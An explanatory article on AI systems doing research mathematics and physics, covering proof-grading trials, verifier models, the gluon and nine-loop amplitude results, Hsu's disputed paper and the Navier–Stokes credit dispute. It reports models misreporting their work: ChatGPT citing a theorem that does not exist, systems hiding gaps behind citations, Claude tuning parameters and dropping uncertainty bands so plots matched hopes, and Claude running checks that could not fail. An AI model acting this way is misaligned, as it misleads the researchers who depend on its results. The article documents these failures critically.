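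ChatGPT's answer to Guth's problem deduced the result in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's own papers. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved. All three referees noticed this. The model's answer on the heat equation cited a real result but treated it as true everywhere. The result holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions, and those exceptions were the whole difficulty. The organisers thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error.

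Abouzaid and colleagues noticed from the referees' reports that the systems tended to work through routine steps in meticulous detail and rush the hardest ones, with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation that didn't support the claim. Referees who go straight to the difficult part of a paper are well placed to catch this, provided they also look up the references. On problem 8, the referees looked up two citations for one claimed fact and found that one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. They spent a long time working out whether the claim was true anyway, and thought it probably was.

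Thirty experts working two eight-hour days would have spent 480 hours, or about 12 hours for each answer and 28 for each correct one. This estimate is rough because the organisers didn't log hours and some of the time went on discussion. ChatGPT's ten answers cost $117, or about $12 each. In October, GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36, but another thirty experts still met for two days to grade the entries.

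Some correct answers also failed to credit earlier work properly. In June three systems solved a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had posed the question. One solution followed the paper line by line in places, down to the diagram labels, without citing it. The referees passed it because the mathematics was right, though they would have expected a journal to immediately reject the same work from a human author. In October only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations.

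### How a verifier model works

Since experts are scarce, developers have models check proofs first. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* describes Aletheia, an agent with three parts, all run by Gemini. A generator writes a proof, and a verifier marks it as complete, in need of fixes or critically flawed. If the proof needs fixes, a reviser makes them. If it is critically flawed, the generator starts again. The loop continues until the verifier marks a proof as complete or the agent stops without one.

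For First Proof, the Google team added a final check. They prompted Gemini to work out independently how to solve the problem, check the proposed proof line by line for unstated assumptions, and rate it correct, fixable or wrong. An answer to problem 3 was rejected at this stage. One version's answer to problem 7 was rated fixable, and Gemini revised it, but it remained critically flawed. The proof relied on a counting rule that holds for finite shapes but can fail for infinite ones. The organisers had seen the same mistake in their own trial.

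A verifier can pass a flawed proof (a missed error) or reject a sound one (a false alarm). *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest human check of missed errors, from Aletheia's earlier run on 700 Erdős problems in December 2025. The verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them and found 137 (68.5 per cent) fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid but answered a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask.

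About two-thirds of the answers the verifier passed were wrong, but the share of all errors it missed could be much lower, because most of the answers it saw were probably wrong. At best, it missed 137 errors out of 625, or 22 per cent, which assumes that it correctly stopped a wrong answer on every one of the other 488 problems. Even a checker that catches nearly four errors in five will pass mostly wrong answers if the problems are hard enough. In February, three of the twelve answers that passed were bad. This suggests a large improvement, but the February problems were different and had all been solved by people.

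Developers also require more votes before accepting a proof. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system for olympiad problems that checks each proof 64 times and accepts it only if at least 60 checks are usable and every usable check gives full marks. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test in theoretical computer science, a proof needs two votes out of three from GPT-5.5. One of the paper's authors read ten accepted proofs and found all of them correct. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if a quarter of the accepted proofs were wrong, a sample of ten would include no wrong proofs about 6 per cent of the time. Repeated votes by one model correct for its random slips, but they don't catch an error that the model misses every time.

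False alarms are harder to measure, since someone has to read the rejected proofs, and the December study gives no figure for them. Two papers show how they can arise. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a checker built on GPT-5.4 on Aletheia's flawed answer to problem 7. The checker had difficulty refuting the real error and was likely to be distracted by a harmless assumption that specialists in the field routinely make. The researchers had to state that assumption explicitly and cut the text down to the first argument before testing whether the checker could find the real error. Software faults can also cause false alarms. In a system described in *Viva La Vida* (2026), three models vote on each proof, and when one of them crashed, the software recorded the crash as a vote to reject. That proof was in fact wrong, but the software would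 have recorded the same vote against a correct one.

Automated checking had mixed results in First Proof. In October, ProofCouncil beat GPT-6 Astra, its main base model, by nine to seven, at about fifty times the cost. MerLean, also built mainly on Astra, got only four. In June, the UCLA harness cost $4,799 and did no better than ChatGPT alone. Siege declined half the problems and still got two of its five answers wrong, a higher share than Astra, which answered everything. Mistakes also get past the companies' own checks. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 within days of its mass release in October. A missed error does more damage when an agent builds on the result before anyone has read it.

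## Physics results that no proof checker can settle

The First Proof referees disagreed about gaps but agreed on what a complete proof would look like. In physics that is often unclear, because a derivation depends on assumptions and approximations that nobody has written down as axioms. Physicists used the theory of the strong nuclear force for half a century without a rigorous definition of it, and supplying one is part of a Millennium problem. Huxiu's *Mathematics has just fallen to AI. Are physicists next?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced that year that it had solved half of the existence question, and that critics called the announcement exaggerated. To check a prediction of such a theory in Lean, someone would first have to choose the axioms, and other physicists could dispute the choice.

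A correct derivation can answer a question that nobody needed answered, and an experiment that could settle the result may be years away. Physicists usually check a result by testing limiting cases or deriving it a second way, but the value of these checks depends on the judgment of the person who chooses them.

### A formula for gluon scattering

Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force. To predict what happens when they collide, physicists compute a scattering amplitude, a number from which they get the probability of each outcome. The standard method adds up Feynman diagrams, one for each way the process can happen. The number of diagrams grows faster than exponentially with the number of gluons, but the sum is sometimes very simple. Each gluon has one of two spin orientations, plus or minus. In 1986 Parke and Taylor gave a single-term formula for two minus gluons and any number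 of plus ones. It holds at "tree level", which leaves out diagrams with closed loops.

Textbook arguments suggest that the tree amplitude for n gluons is zero if only one gluon has negative helicity. Each gluon has a polarisation vector, and a suitable choice of reference direction makes all n vectors perpendicular to one another. Any nonzero term must then pair every polarisation vector with a momentum, but a tree diagram supplies at most n − 2 momenta.

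Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found an exception to the argument that these amplitudes are zero. The argument relies on a choice that involves dividing by a quantity that becomes zero when the momenta line up in a special way, which they call half-collinear. The argument then fails, and the amplitude is not zero. Physicists already knew of this exception for three gluons. For real momenta, the half-collinear arrangement needs a spacetime with two time dimensions, so no collider can test the result.

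The physicists worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, but they couldn't simplify the six-gluon expression, which has 32 terms. They tried an earlier version of ChatGPT in spring 2025, and it "just fumbled," Andrew Strominger of Harvard told the Harvard Gazette (*Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, 2026). In January 2026 he took the problem to OpenAI after Alexandru Lupsasca, a former student who had joined the company, invited him. GPT-5.2 Pro found much shorter expressions for the case in which one incoming minus gluon decays into n − 1 outgoing plus gluons, and from these it guessed a formula for every n.

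In this case one can picture each gluon as an arrow in a plane, with the incoming arrow on one side of a line and all the others on the other side. Let s(a, b) be +1 if the shorter turn from arrow a to arrow b is clockwise, and −1 if it is anticlockwise. Apart from some standard factors, the proposed amplitude is the product of

½ [s(m, m + 1) + s(1, 2 + … + m)]

for m from 2 to n − 1, where 2 + … + m stands for the sum of arrows 2 to m. Every factor is −1, 0 or 1, so the amplitude is too. If the outgoing arrows fan out clockwise in numerical order, all the factors are 1. For six gluons, four factors replace the 32 terms.

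A pattern that holds for three, four, five and six gluons could still fail at seven. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model worked on the problem for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it for all n. The proof uses the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard procedure that builds an amplitude from those of smaller groups of gluons. Because the outgoing arrows all lie on one side of a line, every group of two or more contributes zero. Only one term of the recursion remains, and it can be rewritten as the product above.

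The authors spent a week checking the solution by hand and writing it up. They also tested the formula against several known properties of gluon amplitudes. One is Weinberg's soft theorem, which requires the amplitude to become the one for n − 1 gluons times a known factor when the energy of the last gluon goes to zero. The last factor of the product is the required one, and the others make up the formula for n − 1 gluons. The formula also satisfies the rules for relabelling gluons in a cycle and for adding up amplitudes with the gluons in different orders.

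A wrong formula could satisfy the soft theorem, which only concerns a gluon with almost no energy. The recursion is a much stricter test because it is equivalent to adding up all the Feynman diagrams, and anyone who doubts the formula can run the recursion for seven or eight gluons and compare the results. For a physicist who accepts the recursion, the formula is a theorem. This makes the gluon result unusually easy to certify for physics. Its significance is less certain, and Guevara and colleagues write that the role of these amplitudes in the wider theory is still unclear. A follow-up, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), extends the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

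The paper has five human authors, including Kevin Weil, the OpenAI vice-president who had deleted his post about the Erdős problems four months earlier. Weil signed "on behalf of OpenAI". The introduction states which model guessed the formula and which proved it. Lupsasca called it the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. Anthropic (2026), a competitor, described GPT-5.2's part as pattern recognition and noted that the physicists had found the problem and the special arrangement of momenta. Both descriptions fit the published record, since people made the surprising physical claim and models produced the general formula and its proof. Strominger didn't know whether his team would have found the formula the next day or never.

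### Hsu's test for nonlinear theories

Quantum mechanics is linear, which means the law governing how a system changes doesn't depend on the system's current state. In 1989 Steven Weinberg proposed a nonlinear version to test this. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski soon showed that it would allow faster-than-light signals.

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one particle of a pair with opposite but undecided spins, so the average value of Bob's spin is 0. If Alice measures her particle and finds its spin pointing up, the average for Bob's particle becomes −1. In ordinary quantum mechanics, Bob can't notice the change. But if the law governing his particle depends on that average, the particle immediately starts to behave differently, however far away Alice is.

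In 2025, Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University asked GPT-5 about his 2014 paper on nonlinear theories to see how well it understood the physics, then pressed it to extend the findings to relativistic quantum field theory. Hsu (2026) recalls in *How useful is AI for research?* that the model suggested using a formalism developed by Tomonaga and Schwinger, and that the model's equations became the core of a new paper. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, he says he thinks this was the first published theoretical physics article whose main idea came from an AI.

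Observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so a relativistic theory must give the same predictions however we slice spacetime into successive moments. Tomonaga and Schwinger turned this into a condition on pairs of points too far apart for light to pass between them. Moving the slice forward a little at one point and then at the other must give the same state as moving it in the reverse order. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, derives the condition for a nonlinear theory. It has an extra term because a move at one point changes the state, which may change the law at the other.

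Hsu concluded that nonlinear theories generally fail the condition. One of his examples was a recent model that Kaplan and Rajendran had designed so that no influence travels faster than light. Weinberg's version meets the condition if operations at distant points can't affect each other, but Hsu argued that nonlinear evolution destroys this property.

Physicist Steve Hsu had AI models check each other's work. One instance proposed a step, and another, told to be sceptical, tried to find errors in it. He used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max, and added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final rounds, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*. *Physics Letters B* accepted his paper after peer review, and OpenAI executives cited it as evidence that AI can contribute original ideas to physics.

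Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, at first thought the paper was merely unnecessary, since Gisin and Polchinski had answered the question 35 years earlier. On 7 December 2025 he updated his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) with a more serious objection. *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025) explains it by applying the condition to simple examples. Some linear theories fail the condition because they let what happens at one place depend directly on another. Weinberg's nonlinear theory passes, although Gisin and Polchinski had ruled it out. The condition therefore separates local theories from nonlocal ones and can't be used to determine whether a theory is linear.

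In the comments under the blog post, Hsu replied that the condition does exclude Kaplan and Rajendran's model, so it might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. He agreed that the old results make nonlinear theories look very difficult, but thought they were worth re-examining with field theory, since other researchers were still proposing such models.

Nirmalya Kajuri, another physicist, partly took his side. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Kajuri calls the model's idea neat and says a graduate student who had it would have impressed him. If sensible theories must satisfy the condition, it could still rule out models in which the nonlocality is hard to see. But he pointed out that Torre and Varadarajan had shown in the 1990s that the formalism breaks down in spacetimes with more than two dimensions, even for the simplest field. GPT-5 had not connected this result with the problem. Hsu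 answered that the breakdown concerns evolution over long stretches, while his condition concerns small steps. Varadarajan thinks the small steps are themselves ill-defined.

Lajos Diósi of the Wigner Research Centre in Budapest disputed the conclusion itself. In *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026), he argues that Hsu confused how the state evolves with how the fields evolve. Once this is corrected, he argues, operations at distant points still don't interfere, and the local nonlinear theory satisfies Hsu's condition. Diósi and Oppenheim agree that the condition doesn't exclude such a theory, but Oppenheim holds that the theory violates relativity, whereas Diósi holds that its equations respect relativity and that the faster-than-light signals come only from measurements on entangled particles. By November 2026, *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum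 theory?* (2026) was citing Hsu's analysis as rebutted.

Hsu's paper applies the new test to Weinberg's theory, which physicists already knew was defective, and the theory passes. This result exposed the problem. Hsu could have taken it as a sign that the test was too weak, but he instead added the argument about distant operations, which Diósi rejects and Kajuri considers inconclusive.

Using more models would probably not have helped at the time. Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the published paper, and none found the error until he pointed them towards it. GPT-5.1 then responded that his challenge was exactly right. Several models can all accept every line of a derivation without checking whether the final condition answers the question in the title. The journal's review had also missed the error.

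Hsu said publicly that the main idea was GPT-5's, but in the paper's acknowledgements he wrote that he used models "primarily to check results", format the text and explore related work, and that he takes full responsibility. A reader of Peter Woit's blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* noticed the difference and thought it might break the journal's rules. But Oppenheim praised Hsu for being open about the model's role, which Hsu described in a companion article.

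### Schwartz's two weeks with Claude

Matthew Schwartz of Harvard chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself. When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles, and physicists describe its shape by a number called the C-parameter. Experimenters have measured very precisely how often each value occurs. The distribution has a kink near C = ¾, called the Sudakov shoulder, where the usual approximation, a series of corrections, breaks down. Close to the kink, the corrections contain logarithms so large that cutting off the series gives a spurious spike. Physicists fix this with resummation, which adds up the troublesome parts of all the corrections.

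In the last two weeks of December 2025, Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through the calculation using only text prompts, without editing any files or pasting in his own calculations. *Vibe physics*, his article on Anthropic's website, reports 102 planned tasks, more than 110 drafts and over 40 hours of computing on his own machine. By the end of the third day, Claude had written a 20-page draft with plots that matched expectations.

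Schwartz then read it closely and found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors behind the disagreement. One plot had a band showing the uncertainty of the prediction, which physicists estimate by varying several quantities in the calculation. Claude had left out one set of variations because it made the band too wide, and had then smoothed the curve, so the plot looked just as Schwartz had hoped.

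The most serious mistake was in the factorisation formula, on which the rest of the paper depended. This formula splits the prediction into separately calculable parts for the initial collision, the jets of particles and the low-energy radiation. Claude had copied part of the formula from a different physical system without adapting it, and the result looked so natural that Schwartz missed the problem at first. It took him hours to confirm what was wrong. Once he told Claude which part to derive again, it corrected the formula and redid the calculations.

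Claude did not identify the tests that would show whether its results were right, so Schwartz prescribed them. One was to check that the prediction did not depend on an arbitrary energy scale that physicists introduce to separate the parts. Another was to expand the resummed formula and compare it with the older series term by term. Each test exposed bugs in the equations or the code. Claude carried out each test in about five minutes, while a student who didn't know how might need two weeks.

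Some of Claude's own checks were worthless. When Schwartz asked it to verify the expansion, it produced documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. In another case, it had multiplied the older result by a correction factor, then checked that setting the factor to 1 gave back the older result. That check could not have failed, so it was no evidence that the new formula was correct.

Schwartz also asked GPT and Gemini to check Claude's calculations. They caught some of its errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. But he found a few places where all three had missed terms, including a stray log 4π that none of them could resolve. So he checked the calculations himself and used agreement among the models only as a sign that a result was probably right.

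He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, so working with Claude was roughly six to eleven times faster. He didn't time a comparable project without Claude. His expertise was also essential to the result, and a less experienced user might have stopped at the third day's draft. The paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), came out on 5 January. Its formula gives a firmer basis to a structure that Catani and Webber identified in 1997. Other researchers have begun comparing it with experimental data, which can test the prediction near the kink, though a match would not confirm every step of the derivation.

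Schwartz wanted to list Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server arXiv forbids this because a model can't take responsibility. He thought that was a good point. He wrote in the acknowledgements that Claude performed all the calculations, made the figures and prepared the manuscript, and that he directed the work, validated the calculations and is fully responsible for the content.

### The nine-loop amplitude

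On 25 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had calculated a scattering amplitude for six particles to nine loops. Each loop adds a finer and much more complicated correction. Lance Dixon of the SLAC laboratory in California and his colleagues set the previous record of eight loops in 2023. The calculation is in planar N = 4 super-Yang–Mills theory, an idealised relative of the theory of the strong force. Physicists use it to develop methods, although it doesn't describe the real world.

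At this level the integrals are usually too hard to evaluate directly. The lecture notes *The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026) describe an alternative called the bootstrap. Physicists start from what they know, or can plausibly guess, about the kind of function the answer must be. They then use symmetries and known limits to narrow the possibilities until only one is left. Any limit they didn't need can serve as a check. For example, when two particles travel almost in parallel, the six-particle amplitude must reduce to a simpler, known form. *An eight loop amplitude* lists checks in five kinds of limit. The earlier result passed them all, and a correct nine-loop result must pass them too.

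Claude completed the calculation by two methods, without continuous involvement from researchers. Each cost about $1,000 to $2,000 to run, and one ran on 96 processors for around a week, according to China National Radio's *From physics puzzles to the Goldbach conjecture* (2026). Dixon, who helped verify the result, had thought a direct nine-loop calculation was too difficult and was surprised that Claude managed it.

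This is better evidence than several models agreeing about one derivation. Two methods can share a mistaken assumption, but the same algebra error is unlikely to occur in both. The person best able to recognise a wrong answer also examined the result, and he didn't work for the company. Dixon added that Claude had mostly used tools physicists had developed over many years, and that the real breakthrough would come when AI proposes new physical principles.

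### When calculation is cheap

By autumn 2026, models could often check calculations better than the people who had set them. Suvrat Raju, of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished research problems with known answers, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get nearly 90 per cent right. When the researchers gave it the official solutions to the rest, it produced arguments that the mistakes were in those solutions. These arguments were correct in all but one case, so its final score was 49 out of 50, at less than $3 per problem (Kagan-Kans 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*).

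Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin wrote one of the faulty answers. He now gives Astra one of his old papers each day and says it has comments on almost every one. He doesn't say how many of the comments identify real errors. Even so, this is a large change from December 2025, when three leading models missed the central flaw in Hsu's paper.

Raju's problems had definite answers, so they tested whether a model could calculate, not whether the calculation was worth doing. He plans no second edition. He told Kagan-Kans that physicists can go on asking models about open research, "but that's not an evaluation." Meanwhile, physicists have more papers to evaluate. According to Huxiu, submissions to arXiv's section for theoretical high-energy physics have risen by about 30 per cent in a year, after two decades in which annual growth never exceeded 8 per cent. In quantum gravity,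 models can produce consistent theories that nobody can test, because observing the quantum effects of gravity would need machines far beyond present technology.

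## The priority dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. They come from physics, but the best-known open problem about them is purely mathematical, so Lean can check a solution. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the problem. Mathematicians asked whether the proof answered the question they cared about, and whether OpenAI had benefited from unpublished work by two people who were using its products, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who would release the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that November. Little of the argument was about whether the Navier–Stokes proof was correct.

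### The four official statements

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid of constant density:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

The velocity at each point is u, and the left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid moving with the flow. The right side is the total force on the parcel per unit of mass: νΔu is the force from viscosity (friction between neighbouring layers), −∇p is the force from pressure differences, and f is any outside force, such as gravity. A second equation, ∇·u = 0, means that the fluid can't be compressed.

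Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. It might instead develop a singularity, or blow-up, where the speed grows without limit within a finite time. Real fluids can't move infinitely fast, so the equations would stop describing them at that moment. A much simpler equation, dx/dt = x², shows how such growth can happen. If x starts at 1, then x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. In a fluid, viscosity counteracts runaway growth, and the problem is whether it is always enough to prevent a blow-up.

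Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. It contains four statements, and proving any one of them solves the problem. According to statements A and B, a flow with no external force stays smooth forever, in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). According to statements C and D, smooth motion can break down in those two settings, and the solver may choose a smooth external force to prove it. A and C could therefore both be true, if smooth motion broke down only under certain external forces.

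OpenAI's system proved statements C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the proof starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth force to it. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches until it is long and thin. Its core shrinks and speeds up until the speed becomes infinite, while the total energy stays finite.

The difficulty is keeping the force smooth. Anyone can write down a velocity that becomes infinite, put it into the equation and define the force f as whatever is left over, but f then usually becomes infinite too. In the equation dx/dt = x² + f, for example, x = 2/(1 − t) requires a force of −2/(1 − t)², which becomes infinite at t = 1. However, x = 1/(1 − t) requires no force, because dx/dt and x² cancel even though both become infinite. In OpenAI's solution, the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms also grow without limit,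 and they cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

### Blow-up without a force

According to Scientific American, most specialists leave the force f out of the equations because they had assumed it did not affect whether a blow-up occurs. Many therefore found the result disappointing. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that the result settled the Clay problem but not the main problem for the equations. The Madrid mathematician Diego Córdoba saw nothing odd in including a force, because every known fluid is subject to one. But the force in OpenAI's proof is far more contrived than gravity.

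On 18 September three mathematicians showed that flows like OpenAI's cannot blow up if the force on the fluid is analytic, a stricter condition than smooth (*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, 2026). The values of an analytic function in any small region determine it everywhere else. A force that is merely smooth has more freedom. It can be exactly zero until some moment and then start so gently that all its derivatives at that moment are still zero. A force of zero is analytic, so nobody can turn OpenAI's proof into one about a fluid with no external force by gradually removing the force.

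Other mathematicians were already using OpenAI's solution. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) builds on it to show that, for a fluid that starts at rest, an arbitrarily small change to any smooth force can cause a blow-up by a chosen time. The change is small under a measure that gives little weight to very fine ripples, and the claim fails under stricter measures.

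Buckmaster and Alpöge settled the larger question two months later. Tao (2026) reported on 20 November, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that they had used AI heavily to produce a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no external force, along with a Lean formalisation. They followed one of the routes experts had expected to work. It begins by using a computer to calculate an approximate flow that is discretely self-similar, meaning it repeatedly turns into a smaller and faster copy of itself.

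For any solution of the unforced equations, a copy at half the size and twice the speed is also a solution, and it evolves four times as fast. Suppose a flow takes one second to turn into such a copy. The next stage takes a quarter of a second and the one after that a sixteenth. Infinitely many stages therefore take only 1⅓ seconds in total, and the speed doubles in each one. The energy stays finite because each copy has half the energy of the one before, with an eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit of volume. The factor of two is only an example. The second part of the proof uses rigorous estimates to show that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one.

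This answers the question most specialists had in mind. It would also have satisfied the official rules, since the force in C and D may be zero. Tao found the strategy broadly clear but thought the paper needed more work to count as a professionally written proof. A companion result on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, was further along. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu gave a readable proof of unforced blow-up in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026) and formalised it in Lean. OpenAI had said in September that its own agents had found a proof of unforced Euler blow-up.

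### The method both teams used

The forced results of September all build on work by Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa of CUNEF University in Madrid. They had developed a strategy unlike the ones most mathematicians were using, and Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on it.

Tao (2026) described the strategy in a post on 8 September. A mathematician starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, very fine ripple in one place. The existing flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates, and then the mathematician adds a still finer one. The ripples have hardly any effect on the larger flow that feeds them, so the mathematician can control one stage at a time. Infinitely many stages fit into a finite time because they get shorter and shorter.

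In 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa used this approach to produce a blow-up in the Euler equations, but the force they used could be differentiated only once, not necessarily twice. In 2024 they obtained a blow-up with a smooth source for a simpler equation, which describes fluid seeping through a porous material. They also worked with Fan Zheng on a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity. According to Live Science, almost nobody else in the field was using the method.

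Buckmaster and Alpöge took up the problem about a year before the dispute. The Pioneer's *OpenAI's maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) describes their work as a private collaboration that neither employer officially backed. They used Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's coding agent Codex and other models. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they obtained blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids moved by buoyancy. A week later, the first proof passed verification in Lean. A model had written it, and Buckmaster found it horrendous to read. The pair spent the following weeks trying to turn it into a proper paper.

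They published on 7 September, much earlier than they had planned. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the papers and called the Euler write-up "AI slop". He blamed outside pressure and described his dealings with OpenAI in an accompanying statement. Howlett covered OpenAI's reply the next day in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

| Date | Event | Source |
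|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa publish their first forced blow-ups | *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* |
| About September 2025 | Buckmaster and Alpöge take up the method | Scientific American |
| 15 August 2026 | They obtain blow-up with a smooth force for Euler and Boussinesq | Buckmaster, in The Pioneer |
| 22 August | Lean accepts their first proof | Buckmaster, in The Pioneer |
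| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours and starts its effort | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI | The Pioneer |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish the forced Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 6 September | Lean accepts it, and OpenAI and Buckmaster talk | OpenAI, The Pioneer |
| 7 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge announce forced Euler blow-up | Howlett |
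| 8 September | OpenAI announces forced Navier–Stokes blow-up | OpenAI |
| By 20 November | Buckmaster and Alpöge release the unforced Navier–Stokes proof | Tao |

Outsiders can confirm the published papers and announcements, but the dates between 15 August and 6 September come from the two parties. Their accounts don't conflict on the order of events, and in both, OpenAI started after the rumour began to spread.

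### OpenAI's 10,000 agents

OpenAI says its staff set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other problems. For Navier–Stokes, they gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to others in their group.

Staff also gave the agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these, the unforced Euler problem, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was its best prospect, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler solution. It used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Partway through, it switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model.

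The agents finished about 88 hours after the first one started. The group that found the proof had roughly 10,000 agents working at once. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments that models produce. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean. The manuscript is 166 pages long. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Live Science reports that a customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort.

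Buckmaster says that OpenAI first told him, on 6 September, that the model had just received the problem statement, and told Alpöge that there had been very little human input. He says that colleagues sent Bubeck corrections during the calls, and that it then emerged that a whole team had been involved, that the team had started with the unforced problem and tried easier problems such as Euler, and that Codex had written the prompt Buckmaster had seen. OpenAI's announcement two days later is broadly consistent with the corrected version, which lends some support to Buckmaster's memory of the calls on the points that both cover.

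### Drafts in Codex

Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data, and he did not accuse it of doing so.

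OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of the pair's work before its publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI mathematician who had spoken to Buckmaster, told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof."

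The company went further on 9 September, telling *The New York Times* it was impossible that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months had influenced the system in any way, including through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the statement. It covers the August breakthrough, and so the most valuable drafts, but not the earlier ten months or so of the project. The company's two statements are compatible if older material might have gone into training.

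The proofs themselves are weak evidence of whether OpenAI copied the pair's work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different, and OpenAI points out that its Euler result has no external force, whereas the pair's does. Howlett reports, however, that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. A shared method doesn't show copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published it and OpenAI's agents could read published papers. OpenAI's manuscript cites them. A technical step that appeared only in the pair's private drafts would be stronger evidence of copying, and a mistake found only there would be stronger still.

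The agents' logs could show whether the agents opened such a draft, but not whether the model had been trained on one. To check that, an auditor would have to search the training data for passages from the drafts, which would require the training records, the account settings and the pair's own Codex sessions. OpenAI could give an independent auditor access to all this without publishing it. As of 12 September the company had released neither the full logs nor the material behind its internal investigation, according to The Pioneer, and no independent inquiry had publicly resolved the disagreement.

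Researchers who use these tools face the same uncertainty even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Mills reports that by default OpenAI doesn't train on what business customers enter, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out. Removing names from the data protects a customer's identity, but a competitor could still use an unpublished mathematical idea. A researcher can avoid the risk by running an open-weight model on their own computer, though these models are somewhat weaker.

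Promises about training data also don't address competition between a toolmaker and its customers. Buckmaster paid for the tools out of his research funds, including, he says, a large bill from OpenAI. The company could then spend millions of dollars within a week on a closely related problem.

### What the rumour gave away

OpenAI says a rumour prompted its effort. On 1 September its staff heard that someone had resolved two Millennium problems. Altman said they had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and "were curious if ours could do it too". The company says it realised only later that the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge.

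The rumour was wrong about Navier–Stokes, since the pair had solved the forced Euler problem. It may still have been useful, because someone who believes that current models have just solved a problem has a much better reason to spend millions of dollars on it. Gowers had made a similar point about the unit distance conjecture, where he thought one of the most valuable hints would have been to look for a counterexample.

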